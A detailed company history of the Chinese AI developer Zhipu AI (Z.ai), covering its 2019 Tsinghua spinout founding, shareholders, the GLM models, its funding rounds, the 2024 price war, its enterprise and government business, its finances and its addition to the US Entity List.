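# Zhipu AI: a company history from its 2019 founding to the Z.ai name

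## The university spinout: founding in 2019 and the turn to language models

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models and sells businesses, public bodies and individuals access to them. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in June 2019. It has called itself Z.ai abroad since 2025, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. In its listing document, Zhipu AI reported 2024 revenue of RMB 312.4 million and a loss of RMB 2,958.0 million.

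A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to process and produce language, including computer code. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Model size is usually measured, roughly, by the number of parameters in billions. A developer releases open weights when it lets others download these numbers and run the model, even if the training data stay private. A spinout is a company formed to commercialise university work, usually with the university's staff, technology or money. Its post-money valuation is its value at the share price set in a funding round, including the money raised.

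### The Knowledge Engineering Group and AMiner

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department. The group studied how to convert unstructured text into knowledge graphs, databases in which people, papers, institutions and topics are points and the relations between them are links. The *pu* in the company's name is the last character of the Chinese term for a knowledge graph, hence the English name "Knowledge Atlas".

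Three of the later founders met there, according to Caixin Global (2026). Tang Jie received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2006. Zhang Peng joined the group in 2005, after a master's degree. Liu Debing, who had a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined the university as a senior engineer in 2013.

The group's best-known product was AMiner, a free academic search service that began in 2006 and has since had more than 30 million users, according to Caixin. AMiner collects papers and researchers' profiles, works out who wrote each paper, and connects each person to co-authors, employers and subjects, so users can search for experts on a topic as well as papers. The hard part is telling researchers apart, because many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. A database can mistakenly merge two researchers called Zhang Wei into one profile.

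Searching was free, but the database behind the search had buyers. A research funder needs reviewers who know a field and have not published with the applicant. A local government may want a list of specialists to recruit, and a firm may want to know which laboratories lead in a technology. The group could answer all of these questions from the same graph and charge a fee for a report or a custom-built system. Zhipu would later sell its models to similar institutional customers. In its listing document, the company cited steady revenue from early knowledge-graph products as one reason its valuation rose between its first two funding rounds.

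### The founding shareholders

The company was founded on 11 June 2019, a date that Chang and Li (2025) of the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES also give. Its registered capital, the sum that shareholders undertake to pay in, was RMB 10 million. The history chapter of the listing document gives the following split, which totals slightly over 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Founding shareholder | Stake | Description |
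|---|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai | 49.38% | Partnership under Liu Debing's control |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% | Co-founder |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% | Technology-transfer company |
| CAS Star | 10.67% | Venture capital fund |
| Li Juanzi | 4.00% | Co-founder |
| Liu Debing | 0.80% | Co-founder |
| Xu Bin | 0.80% | Co-founder |
| Zhang Peng | 0.40% | Co-founder |

Liu held only 0.80 per cent of the new company directly, but he also controlled Beijing Lianpai's shares. He was Lianpai's general partner, which meant he ran the partnership and decided how it voted, and he owned about 92.70 per cent of it. Wang Shaolan held another 4.21 per cent, and two other limited partners, who share in the proceeds without running the business, held the rest. With Lianpai's shares and his own, Liu could vote 50.18 per cent of the new company, a bare majority. Tang was by far the largest individual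 holder after him. Zhang Peng, who would become chief executive, held RMB 40,000 of the registered capital.

In August 2021 Lianpai transferred 12 per cent of the company to two partnerships that hold shares for employees, at roughly the nominal value of the capital. This reduced Lianpai's stake to 37.38 per cent. Liu became the sole general partner of both partnerships, so he kept control of the votes on the transferred shares while employees received the economic benefit.

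Accounts of the founding name two, three or six founders. The listing document names six: Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin, Zhang Peng and Wang Shaolan. Liu is chairman, Zhang is chief executive and Li is a non-executive director (a board member without a management post), roles also recorded on etnet's *Company Information*, a Hong Kong market-data page. Caixin describes Tang as chief scientist. The listing document describes Xu, a colleague from the Knowledge Engineering Group, only as a co-founder with a small direct stake, and Wang as a co-founder who held his stake entirely through Lianpai.

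The shorter lists of founders are based on narrower criteria. Caixin names Tang, Zhang and Liu, who divided technology, commercial work and capital between them. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) credits the founding to two Tsinghua professors, Tang and Li, which leaves out the people who ran the business. All the founders except Wang agreed to act in concert with Lianpai and the two employee partnerships, and together the group held 33.03 per cent before the listing. Chang and Li single out Tang and Liu as the effective controllers.

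### What came from Tsinghua

Most descriptions of Zhipu use some form of the word "spinout". TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) describes the company as "spun" from the computer science department, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) traces it to the research results of the Knowledge Engineering Group. These descriptions are right about the people and the research, since the founding team came largely from one laboratory and the first products continued its work.

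It is less clear whether Tsinghua owned part of Zhipu. The university is not among the eight founding shareholders. The closest to a university investor was Huakong Technology Transfer, which held 11.99 per cent. Tsinghua University (2026) lists Huakong beside the university's own research office as a service body in another transfer, that of computing technology to the Shanghai company Infinigence AI, so Huakong did business on the university's behalf in at least that case. This does not show that the university owned Huakong or that Huakong bought its Zhipu shares for the university. The listing document classes Huakong as an independent third party, but that term concerns its links to Zhipu and the people who control Zhipu, not its links to Tsinghua.

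Infinigence is also a useful comparison because Tsinghua formally transferred technology to it. The company registered in May 2023. Tsinghua licensed some of its patents to Infinigence that December and exchanged the technology for shares in March 2025. Zhipu's founding capital shows no such exchange. But a licence would not appear there, so Tsinghua's absence from the shareholder list is weak evidence that Zhipu received no university technology.

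University policy may explain part of the structure. According to *清华大学技术转移实践与探索* (2022), a set of Tsinghua University slides on technology transfer, when the university invests its technology in a start-up in exchange for shares, neither the university nor its teachers should be the controlling shareholder, the largest single shareholder or the person in actual control, and a professional team should manage the business. Teachers should not normally be senior executives, but with permission they may serve as chief scientists, advisers, directors or supervisors.

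Zhipu largely fits that model. Tang had a large stake but not the largest and became chief scientist, Li took a non-executive seat, and Liu and Zhang ran the company. Unlike in the model, though, Tang and Li belong to the group of controlling shareholders. The slides date from October 2022, so they are weak evidence of what the university required in 2019. They do suggest that Zhipu was one of many spinouts, since Tsinghua counted 218 companies derived from its technology between 2015 and 2020.

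The only technology contributed at a stated price came from a firm called Innovation Zhiyuan, which paid for its shares entirely in intellectual property. It did so in the angel round, the company's first outside financing after its founding. An appraisal as of 31 March 2021 valued the property at about RMB 20.37 million, and Innovation Zhiyuan received RMB 526,316 of new registered capital in return, or 5 per cent of the enlarged company. "Zhiyuan" is also the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with which Zhipu's founders worked closely. The property may have originated there, but the shared name is weak evidence for that.

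Eight investors paid RMB 152 million in cash in the Series A round, under agreements from 2021. Tongzhi Investments put in RMB 47 million, the venture fund Dachen Chuanghong RMB 37 million, and a fund with the Huakong name, which the financier Zhang Yang ultimately controls, RMB 20 million. The round valued Zhipu at RMB 700 million before the investment and RMB 852 million after it, giving the new investors just under 18 per cent. Zhipu was a spinout in staff and research from the start, but most of the money it could spend came from ordinary venture investors. It raised far larger rounds from 2022.

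### GPT-3 and Wudao 2.0

The founders had set up a knowledge-graph company, but GPT-3 changed their plans. The American company OpenAI described the model, which had 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, yet it could translate, answer questions or summarise when a user showed it a few examples. This was uncomfortable for a group that had built separate programs to extract names, sort authors and classify topics, because one general model might do much of this work and a great deal else.

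Caixin reports that Zhipu committed itself to large models after GPT-3 appeared, and TechNode likewise dates the company's language-model research to 2020. Some later accounts wrongly credit ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, more than two years after the decision and three months after Zhipu released its own model with over 100 billion parameters.

Zhipu's first large project was a collaboration on Wudao 2.0, a model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in June 2021. Tang led the project. Wudao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but the comparison is somewhat generous. Wudao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, which divides its parameters into many blocks and uses only a few of them on any one piece of text. Such a model can do far less computing per word than its size suggests.

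Even so, training took too long and cost too much for a company that had raised RMB 152 million. Zhipu turned to smaller models of its own design and in September 2021 released the ten-billion-parameter GLM-10B. Caixin reports that by the end of the year the company had decided to return to models with more than 100 billion parameters, because larger models performed better on tasks outside their training.

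### How GLM learns

GLM stands for General Language Model. Zhengxiao Du, Tang and colleagues published the method in 2021, and it became the name of Zhipu's whole model family. It trains a model to fill in blanks, and a short sentence is enough to show how:

> The old library opens at nine on Sundays.

The training program removes two stretches of text, "library" and "at nine", and leaves one blank for each:

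> The old ____ opens ____ on Sundays.

The model has to restore the missing words, filling the blanks in random order. Suppose it starts with the later one. It predicts "at" from the damaged sentence, then "nine" from the damaged sentence plus "at", and then a signal that the blank is complete. Next it predicts "library", using both the damaged sentence and the restored words "at nine". At each step the model assigns a probability to the correct word, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the product of those probabilities. Because a blank looks the same whether it hides one word or ten, the model must also learn how much to write.

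This arrangement combines two older methods. GPT models read from left to right, so a GPT model predicting "library" can use only "The old", which could as easily be followed by "man". BERT, a Google model from 2018, can also use "opens" and "Sundays", but it predicts each hidden word separately and writes longer passages poorly. GLM interprets each remaining word using the words on both sides of it, and writes the missing words in sequence. Each missing word has two position numbers, one for the blank's place in the sentence and one for the word's place within the blank.

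If the blank is long and comes at the end, filling it is ordinary text generation. The method therefore suited a general model, because the same training could teach it both to understand a passage and to continue one.

### GLM-130B

GLM-130B, which Zhipu and Tsinghua released in August 2022, applied the method to 130 billion parameters. Aohan Zeng, Xiao Liu and colleagues, most of them from the university, described the work in *GLM-130B* (2022). They trained the model from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 96 Nvidia DGX-A100 machines with eight chips each, or 768 chips in total. If all the chips ran throughout, the training took a little over a million chip-hours. Zhipu sponsored the computing and its parent laboratory helped carry out the research, so the two were still hard to separate three years after the company's founding.

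The model processed about 400 billion tokens (words and word fragments), roughly half of them English and half Chinese. The English came from the Pile, a public collection of 1.2 terabytes. Most of the Chinese came from WudaoCorpora, a terabyte of text gathered for the earlier Wudao project. Zeng and colleagues added 250 gigabytes from Chinese forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. Blank-filling took up 95 per cent of the training, mostly with long blanks at the end of a passage, and the remaining 5 per cent consisted of set tasks with instructions.

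During training at this scale, the error would suddenly jump and sometimes not come down again, and much of the paper concerns ways to prevent this. One remedy was to make smaller adjustments to the layer that turns tokens into numbers, where the jumps tended to start. In the team's tests, the model beat the original GPT-3 on a range of English benchmarks and beat Baidu's ERNIE Titan 3.0, which had twice as many parameters, on Chinese ones.

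Caixin reports that Zhipu bought used graphics chips from game developers in this period to save money. These are unlikely to have been used for the main training run, which used DGX-A100 data-centre machines, but they may have served for experiments or for running the trained model. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 260 gigabytes. Zeng and colleagues compressed them to four bits per parameter, or 65 gigabytes, with little loss of accuracy, and the model then fitted on four RTX 3090 cards, which Nvidia sold to gamers. Researchers could apply to download the weights, but few university laboratories had the hardware to run them. The open model that spread widely was the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM-6B, released in March 2023.

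## The "AI tiger": products and private money in the boom after ChatGPT

ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in Chinese companies that trained their own language models. The Chinese press called the competition among them the "war of a hundred models", and by 2024 reporters and investors were calling the leading start-ups the "six little tigers of large models", or "AI tigers" in English. The name plays on the four Asian tigers, the fast-growing economies of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

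In the first half of 2024, English-language reports usually listed four tigers: Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Baichuan. By that autumn they usually listed six, adding 01.AI and StepFun. The wording still varies. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring* uses "six AI mini tigers", while Juro Osawa of The Information writes of "six little dragons". Nobody set criteria for membership, but in practice a tiger was a young company whose main business was large models and that was funded by outside investors, which excluded Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance.

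| Company | Base | Began | Best-known founder | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing | June 2019 | Tang Jie | GLM models |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Around the start of 2022 | Yan Junjie | Talkie companion app |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Kimi chatbot |
| Baichuan | Beijing | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan | Baichuan models |
| 01.AI | Beijing | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee | Yi models |
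| StepFun | Shanghai | 2023 | Jiang Daxin | Step models |

Four of the six tigers were founded after ChatGPT came out, and MiniMax was founded less than a year before it. Zhipu was more than three years old when ChatGPT was released and had already trained GLM-130B. Yang Zhilin, who founded its new rival Moonshot, had co-authored the GLM paper with Tang.

### ChatGLM, Qingyan and GLM-4

When the boom began, Zhipu had a head start in training models but no chatbot. GLM-130B could complete text but had not been trained to hold a conversation. Zhipu trained its models further on questions paired with good answers and on people's judgements of the models' replies. In March 2023 it released the results as ChatGLM, a large model that it hosted itself, and ChatGLM-6B, a small one with open weights.

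ChatGLM-6B spread because ordinary computers could run it. Its weights took up about three gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, as GLM-130B's had been, and the model then worked on a consumer graphics card with six gigabytes of memory. Students could run it at home, and banks could try it on confidential documents without sending them to anyone, then decide whether to pay for a larger model and for help installing it.

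Zhipu earned nothing from the downloads, but it credits them with helping it raise money. In its listing document, it attributes the rise in its valuation between rounds B2 and B3 to customers' warm reception of the two ChatGLM models, and the next rise to the models' continuing influence in the market. Investors' enthusiasm for the whole sector must also have played a part.

China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, required companies whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Zhipu opened its chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, to the public at the end of that month. It was among the first products to complete the process, along with products from Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan and MiniMax. Clearance probably mattered as much for sales to institutions as for the public launch, since a hospital or ministry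 could buy from a supplier that regulators had already examined.

GLM-4 followed in January 2024. It could handle about 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a long book, and could choose which tools to use for a request. Asked to chart a company's sales, for example, it could search the web for the figures, write a short program to plot them and return the chart. Zhipu built much of its later product range on GLM-4. During 2024 the company added GLM-4V for images, the video generator CogVideoX, the voice model GLM-4-Voice and AutoGLM, which operates a phone for the user.

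Zhipu's research and development spending rose from RMB 84.4 million in 2022 to RMB 528.9 million in 2023 and RMB 2,195.4 million in 2024. Over the three years, it totaled RMB 2.81 billion, nearly six times the company's revenue.

### Rounds B1 to B5

Investors paid for most of it. The five rounds from B1 to B5 brought in RMB 3.81 billion and raised the post-money valuation more than sixfold. The amounts below, in millions of RMB, come from the listing document.

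| Round | Completed | Amount | Main investors | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | February 2022 | 208.0 | Legend Capital 125.0; Qiming 83.0 | 2,108.0 |
| B2 | July–August 2023 | 410.1 | Meituan 300.0; Legend Capital 31.4 | 3,210.1 |
| B3 | November 2023–January 2024 | 609.0 | Trend Mega 255.3; Shanghai Yunya 150.0 | 4,572.0 |
| B4 | August 2024 | 1,228.8 | Tencent 200.0; Beijing Shunying 150.0 | 7,228.8 |
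| B5 | November 2024 | 1,358.9 | Shanghai Feiya 400.0; Prosperity7 213.0; Legend Capital funds 200.9; Beijing's AI industry fund 200.0 | 13,358.9 |

The B1 round almost certainly closed in February 2022, although the English translation of the listing document gives February 2023 in its description of the round. The document's table of all the rounds lists agreements in January and February 2022 and a last payment on 24 February 2022. In a press release on PR Newswire (2026), the venture firm Qiming recalled co-leading the round in early 2022 and said the money supported the development of GLM-130B, whose training began that May.

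Zhipu's valuation rose sixfold, but its price per share, adjusted for a later share split, only tripled, from RMB 14.24 in B1 to RMB 43.00 in B5, because the number of shares roughly doubled. The food-delivery company Meituan invested RMB 300 million through a subsidiary, Tianjin Sankuai, and bought no more shares from Zhipu. Its stake fell from 8.26 per cent in June 2024 to 4.27 per cent a year later as Zhipu issued shares to others.

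Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invested through Guangxi Tencent Venture Capital. Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested through P7 China Holdings. Shanghai Yunya and Shanghai Feiya appear to be vehicles of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Together they invested RMB 600 million across the B3, B4 and B5 rounds, twice as much as Meituan.

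No subscriber in these five rounds has Alibaba's name, although two news reports name it as a backer: Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) and The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025), which cites the corporate database Tianyancha. Ant's investment does not account for Alibaba's, because Yicai Global lists the two as separate investors. Alibaba may have invested through Trend Mega Limited, the largest subscriber in B3, which invested in the autumn of 2023, about when Zhipu announced Alibaba's support. The timing and size of that investment fit, but they do not establish who owned Trend Mega.

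Some of the money was public. The National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a state pension reserve, supplied about 98 per cent of one of the Legend Capital funds, and Beijing's AI industry fund joined round B5. Government investors took a much larger part in round B6.

### Two announcements against the filing

In October 2023 Zhipu announced that it had raised more than RMB 2.5 billion so far that year, and named Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant, Xiaomi and the venture firm HongShan among its investors. By then only the B2 round had closed, for RMB 410.1 million. The first stage of B3 added RMB 457.0 million in November, bringing the total from completed rounds in 2023 to RMB 867.1 million, about a third of the announced figure.

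The announced sum most likely included money that investors had promised but not yet paid. B2, B3 and B4 together come to RMB 2,247.9 million, about 90 per cent of that sum. This would explain why Zhipu named Tencent as an investor in October 2023, although Tencent's subscription was part of B4, which closed ten months later. Purchases of existing shares may account for part of the remaining gap, since they bring in investors without bringing the company any money. CAS Star, one of the founding shareholders, sold some of its stake to Shanghai Yunya in October 2023. Adding B1 would bring the total to RMB 2,455.9 million, close to the announced 2.5 billion, but Zhipu had received the B1 money in 2022.

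The second case fits less well. In May 2024 the press reported that Prosperity7 was joining a round of about $400 million at a valuation of about $3 billion. Prosperity7 invested in the B5 round, which closed that November. At roughly RMB 7.2 to the dollar, its contribution was about $30 million, the round totaled about $189 million, and the post-money valuation was about $1.9 billion. B4 and B5 together come to $359 million, which is near the reported amount, but Zhipu reached the reported valuation only in B6. The report may have described terms still under negotiation.

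Press totals also tend to be higher than those in the listing document. The Star reported more than RMB 10 billion of funding by April 2025, while the listing document shows RMB 8.36 billion by the end of May, including the intellectual property in the angel round. Yicai Global counts 15 rounds and the filing eight, but most of the difference disappears if each instalment is counted separately, since B5 had three and B6 had five. The common claim that all six tigers were worth over $1 billion by early 2024 is doubtful for Zhipu, which was valued at about $635 million after B3 and just passed $1 billion with B4.

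### The price war and the OpenAI cut-off

Raising money became more urgent in May 2024, when the price of using AI models in China collapsed. Developers usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model company's servers and receive a reply. They pay for the tokens processed. DeepSeek, a laboratory financed by a hedge fund, started the cuts with a cheap new model. Zhipu reduced the price of GLM-3-Turbo, one of its smaller models, from RMB 5 to RMB 1 per million tokens. ByteDance soon went lower, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two of its models free.

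At these prices even busy customers brought in very little. Summarising 10,000 customer calls of 2,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens, which on GLM-3-Turbo would have cost RMB 100 before the cut and RMB 20 after it. Alibaba could accept this because a developer who came for a cheap model might go on to rent storage and servers. Zhipu had no such business, a weakness that Osawa identifies in the smaller Chinese AI firms generally. It still cut its prices along with the rest of the market, and in August 2024 it made GLM-4-Flash, another small model, free.

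The price cuts did limited damage to Zhipu's accounts, mainly because API sales were still a small part of its business. All cloud services together made up 15.5 per cent of its revenue in 2024, and they grew from RMB 11.9 million to RMB 48.5 million despite the cuts. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 64.6 to 56.3 per cent, though price cuts are only one possible cause. Competition for users is clearer in Zhipu's selling and marketing spending, which was RMB 387.5 million in 2024, more than its total revenue.

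OpenAI had never officially offered its API in mainland China, but many developers there used it anyway. Late that June, it warned them that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Zhipu responded within a day or so with a "special migration" programme. It offered developers 150 million free tokens and training on moving their software to GLM, and it promised heavy users free tokens to match their volume at OpenAI. Alibaba and Baidu made similar offers.

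Switching was fairly easy. A developer had to point the software at a new address, replace the access key and check that instructions written for GPT still worked. This helped Zhipu win customers, but they could leave for a cheaper supplier just as easily. By early 2026 Zhipu felt able to charge more. In a March 2026 filing under its listed name, Knowledge Atlas, it reported more than 242,000 paying developers on its coding subscription and a 30 per cent price rise that February, and argued that the market was leaving a "blind price war" behind.

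### The six tigers in 2026

The label fitted Zhipu best in 2024, when all six companies were raising money to build competing general models. Their businesses have since diverged. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, according to the broker KGI (2026). KGI describes Zhipu as selling API access and a coding tool to businesses, and MiniMax as earning much of its revenue abroad, where it has grown with Talkie. Zhipu has since planned to raise another RMB 15 billion through a share sale in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

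Moonshot has continued to raise private money. Signalbase, a vendor of funding data, reports a $2 billion round at a $20 billion valuation, but it partly confuses Moonshot with a website-optimisation company of the same name, so the figures need confirmation from another source. StepFun kept training its own models and focused on putting them in phones and cars. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine in 2025. Early that year, 01.AI stopped training the largest models, moved part of its training team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and turned to building business software on other companies' models, including DeepSeek's.

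## The enterprise and government supplier: customers, state investors and the US Entity List

Most of Zhipu's revenue has come from selling models to institutions, usually for installation on their own machines. Many of the buyers belong to the Chinese state, and from late 2024 so did many of the investors. Commentators therefore often call the company "state-backed", which can mean that public bodies buy its products, that they buy its shares, or that officials decide what it builds or whom it serves. Contracts document the sales, and the shareholder register documents the investments in detail. The claim that officials direct the company rests mainly on a short finding by the US government and an account by OpenAI, a competitor.

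### How an on-premise sale works

In an on-premise deployment, the customer buys or sets aside its own servers with AI chips, and Zhipu installs the model on them. Zhipu trains the model further on the customer's material if necessary and connects it to the customer's databases. The customer's staff then test the system. Zhipu records the revenue when the customer accepts the system, and sets some money aside for repairs under warranty. In a cloud deployment, the model stays on servers that Zhipu arranges, and the customer pays by subscription or by use.

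Postal Savings Bank of China, which has hundreds of millions of customers, uses Zhipu's technology in its anti-money-laundering system. Chinese banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. Conventional software can flag an account that receives forty small transfers in a day and is emptied that night. An analyst must then read the account history, the customer's file and the notes on earlier alerts to work out whether the owner is laundering money or is a stallholder paying a supplier. A language model can collect the relevant passages and draft a report for the analyst to check.

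To do so, the model has to process names, balances and the bank's suspicions about particular people. A bank has good reason not to send these to another company's servers. If the model runs in the bank's own data centre, the records stay there, and the bank decides who may query the model and when to replace it. Ministries have similar reasons, and some of their networks have no internet connection. A manufacturer may want to protect designs and process settings, or to keep the system working when the factory's connection fails.

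Another reason, according to Zhipu's listing document, is that some companies do not want to buy AI from a technology giant that competes with them. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy Zhipu used for its market figures, ranked Zhipu second among sellers of large models to Chinese institutions in 2024, with 6.6 per cent of revenue. The leader had 9.4 per cent and the third-placed company 6.4 per cent.

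Sales to the state are hard to count. The state controls Postal Savings Bank, for example, but the bank buys software for its own commercial and regulatory reasons. A 2025 deal in Hangzhou is more clearly public-sector business. It was worth RMB 61.28 million, equal to about a fifth of Zhipu's 2024 revenue. Zhipu has also developed models that monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times for city transport authorities. On-premise revenue is a poor measure of government revenue because private companies buy on-premise systems too. By September 2025 the company had more than 12,000 institutional customers of all kinds.

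### Revenue, costs and losses

The 2025 figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, except the customer share, which covers only the first half of the year. That share and the earlier figures come from the listing document. Amounts are in millions of RMB.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 724.3 |
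| On-premise share of revenue | 95.5% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Share from five largest customers | 55.4% | 61.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% (first half) |
| Gross margin | 54.6% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 41.0% |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 3,180.4 |
| Research per yuan of revenue | 1.47 | 4.25 | 7.03 | 4.39 |
| Net loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 4,718.2 |

Revenue more than doubled every year, and Zhipu came to depend less on a few large customers, though the largest still provided 19.0 per cent of revenue in 2024. On-premise income is uneven within the year because Zhipu books it when customers accept the work. In 2024 it booked about 90 per cent of this income in the second half, perhaps because institutions like to finish projects before their budgets close.

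Research spending per yuan of revenue peaked at RMB 7.03 in 2024. It fell to RMB 4.39 in 2025 because revenue grew faster than research spending, which still rose by 45 per cent. Gross profit that year was RMB 296.7 million, about nine per cent of research spending. Zhipu attributes the growth in research spending through mid-2025 to a larger team and much larger purchases of computing services and hardware.

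Zhipu also records computing fees as a cost of serving customers. These fees rose from RMB 12.0 million in 2023 to RMB 30.2 million in 2024, and reached RMB 35.8 million in the first half of 2025 alone. For all of 2025, the direct costs of sales tripled to RMB 427.7 million, mainly because of computing. Capital expenditure fell from RMB 462.3 million to RMB 74.7 million, which would be consistent with the company renting more of its computing and buying less.

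The net losses somewhat overstate the cash that Zhipu lost. Early investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares in some circumstances, so the accounts treated their investment as a growing debt. Zhipu also publishes an adjusted loss that excludes the growth in this debt, employees' share awards and listing costs. The adjusted loss was RMB 2,465.6 million in 2024 and RMB 3,182.0 million in 2025. The 2025 figure was more than four times that year's revenue.

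Custom projects partly explain why more sales did not quickly close the gap. Once a cloud model is running, a new customer mostly adds computing costs. But a new on-premise customer may have its own chips, old databases and security rules, which Zhipu has to send staff to deal with. Wages made up 54 per cent of Zhipu's direct costs in 2024, and computing 22 per cent. In 2025 the gross margin on on-premise work fell from 66.0 to 48.8 per cent. Knowledge Atlas Technology attributes the fall to the extra staff and other resources it needed for delivery.

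On-premise work produced 99 per cent of Zhipu's gross profit in 2024, when cloud services barely covered their direct costs, and 88 per cent in 2025. But Zhipu would have needed many more such projects to pay for training its models.

### Round B6 and the local governments

Zhipu used about RMB 327 million of cash a month in the first half of 2025. Its B6 round, completed in stages between December 2024 and May 2025, raised RMB 4,377 million, enough for about 13 months at that rate. The round was larger than the previous five combined and valued Zhipu at RMB 24.4 billion.

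A state-backed fund gets its main funding from a government body or is ultimately controlled by one. In China, that body is often a state-assets commission, which manages a government's holdings in companies. The table shows the government behind each fund.

| Investor in B6 | RMB million | Government behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | 950 | Wuqing District, Tianjin |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | 500 | Haidian District, Beijing |
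| Zhuhai Huafa | 500 | City of Zhuhai |
| Zhihui Linghang | 500 | Pudong New District, Shanghai |
| Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | 350 | City of Hangzhou |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | 300 | Daxing District, Beijing |
| High-tech Orinno | 300 | Chengdu High-tech Zone |
| Beijing's AI industry fund | 200 | City of Beijing |
| Shangcheng Linghang | 100 | Apparently Shangcheng District, Hangzhou |
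| Legend Capital funds | 250 | 50 almost entirely from the national social security fund |
| Tianchuang, Lenovo, Xiarui and Xinglian Zhaoji | 427 | None identified |

The nine local funds supplied RMB 3.7 billion, or about 85 per cent of the round. Private managers run the Tianjin fund, which got two-thirds of its money from Wuqing District, and the Shanghai fund, which got nearly all of its money from Pudong. Government bodies supplied the money for the Haidian, Daxing and Zhuhai funds and also control their managers.

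Press reports of these investments name the right investors but are less reliable about the amounts. In March 2025 the press reported RMB 300 million from Chengdu and more than RMB 1 billion from Hangzhou. The Chengdu figure matches the filing exactly, but the filing shows only RMB 450 million from the two Hangzhou funds, so the larger figure may have included other investors in the same stage of the round. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reports RMB 1 billion from two Shanghai investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, who announced their investment that July. The filing shows RMB 500 million, invested through a fund in which a Zhangjiang subsidiary holds about a fifth. Zhipu issued no more shares between the end of June and its listing, so the other RMB 500 million either went elsewhere or was still only promised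 when Zhipu listed.

Some state money reached Zhipu through other funds. The Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) reports an investment in the company by a fund from Chongchuan, a district of Nantong in Jiangsu province. The Chongchuan fund is a fund of funds, which normally buys stakes in other funds, and the shareholder table does not list it by name. A company under the Xiamen city government also supplied 70 per cent of the money in one of the Legend Capital funds.

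Local governments in China often invest in a company on the understanding that it will open an office, hire people and pay taxes in their area. Zhipu's subsidiaries suggest that it made such deals. In October 2024 it set up Tianjin Knowledge Atlas with registered capital of RMB 950 million, exactly the amount the Tianjin fund invested two months later. Beijing Knowledge Xingyao, set up that September, has registered capital of RMB 300 million, the same amount as the Daxing investment. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The matching sums do not prove that the investments came with conditions. Conditions of this kind would have given the investors influence over where Zhipu did business, but not over what its models do.

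### Who held the votes

Before the listing, the nine local funds together held about 16 per cent of Zhipu. Including the social security money, the Xiamen-backed Legend Capital fund and Dachen Chuanghong, an early investor whose manager belongs to a Hunan provincial body, brings the share to about 20 per cent. The founders' group held 33.03 per cent and voted together. Each local fund answered to a different authority, and some of these authorities compete with one another for companies.

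Under Chinese company law, changes to a company's articles or capital need two-thirds of the votes cast at a meeting. The founders held just under a third of all shares, so they could not have passed such a change alone, but they could probably have blocked one because some shareholders usually stay away.

Investors who bought in before the listing nevertheless had powers beyond their votes. They had rights to nominate directors and to sell their shares back, and they approved Zhipu's annual budget for spending their money. The buy-back rights lapsed when the company first applied to list, and the other special rights ended when it listed.

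The issue of new shares then reduced the founders' group's stake to about 30.2 per cent. Liu Debing had about 23.1 per cent on the first day of trading, including the H shares (the class that trades in Hong Kong) held by the two employee partnerships he controls. The 20.82 per cent that etnet gives excludes those shares.

These figures make it unlikely that state investors could have run Zhipu through shareholder votes. They are weaker evidence on whether the state directed the company at all, since Chinese officials can also influence a company as regulators and customers, without holding shares.

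### The Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which names organisations that need special permission to receive goods and technology under US export rules. The department said the companies had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meant a military contract, joint research or something less direct. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that the listing would have no substantial effect, because the company had mastered the core technology of large models.

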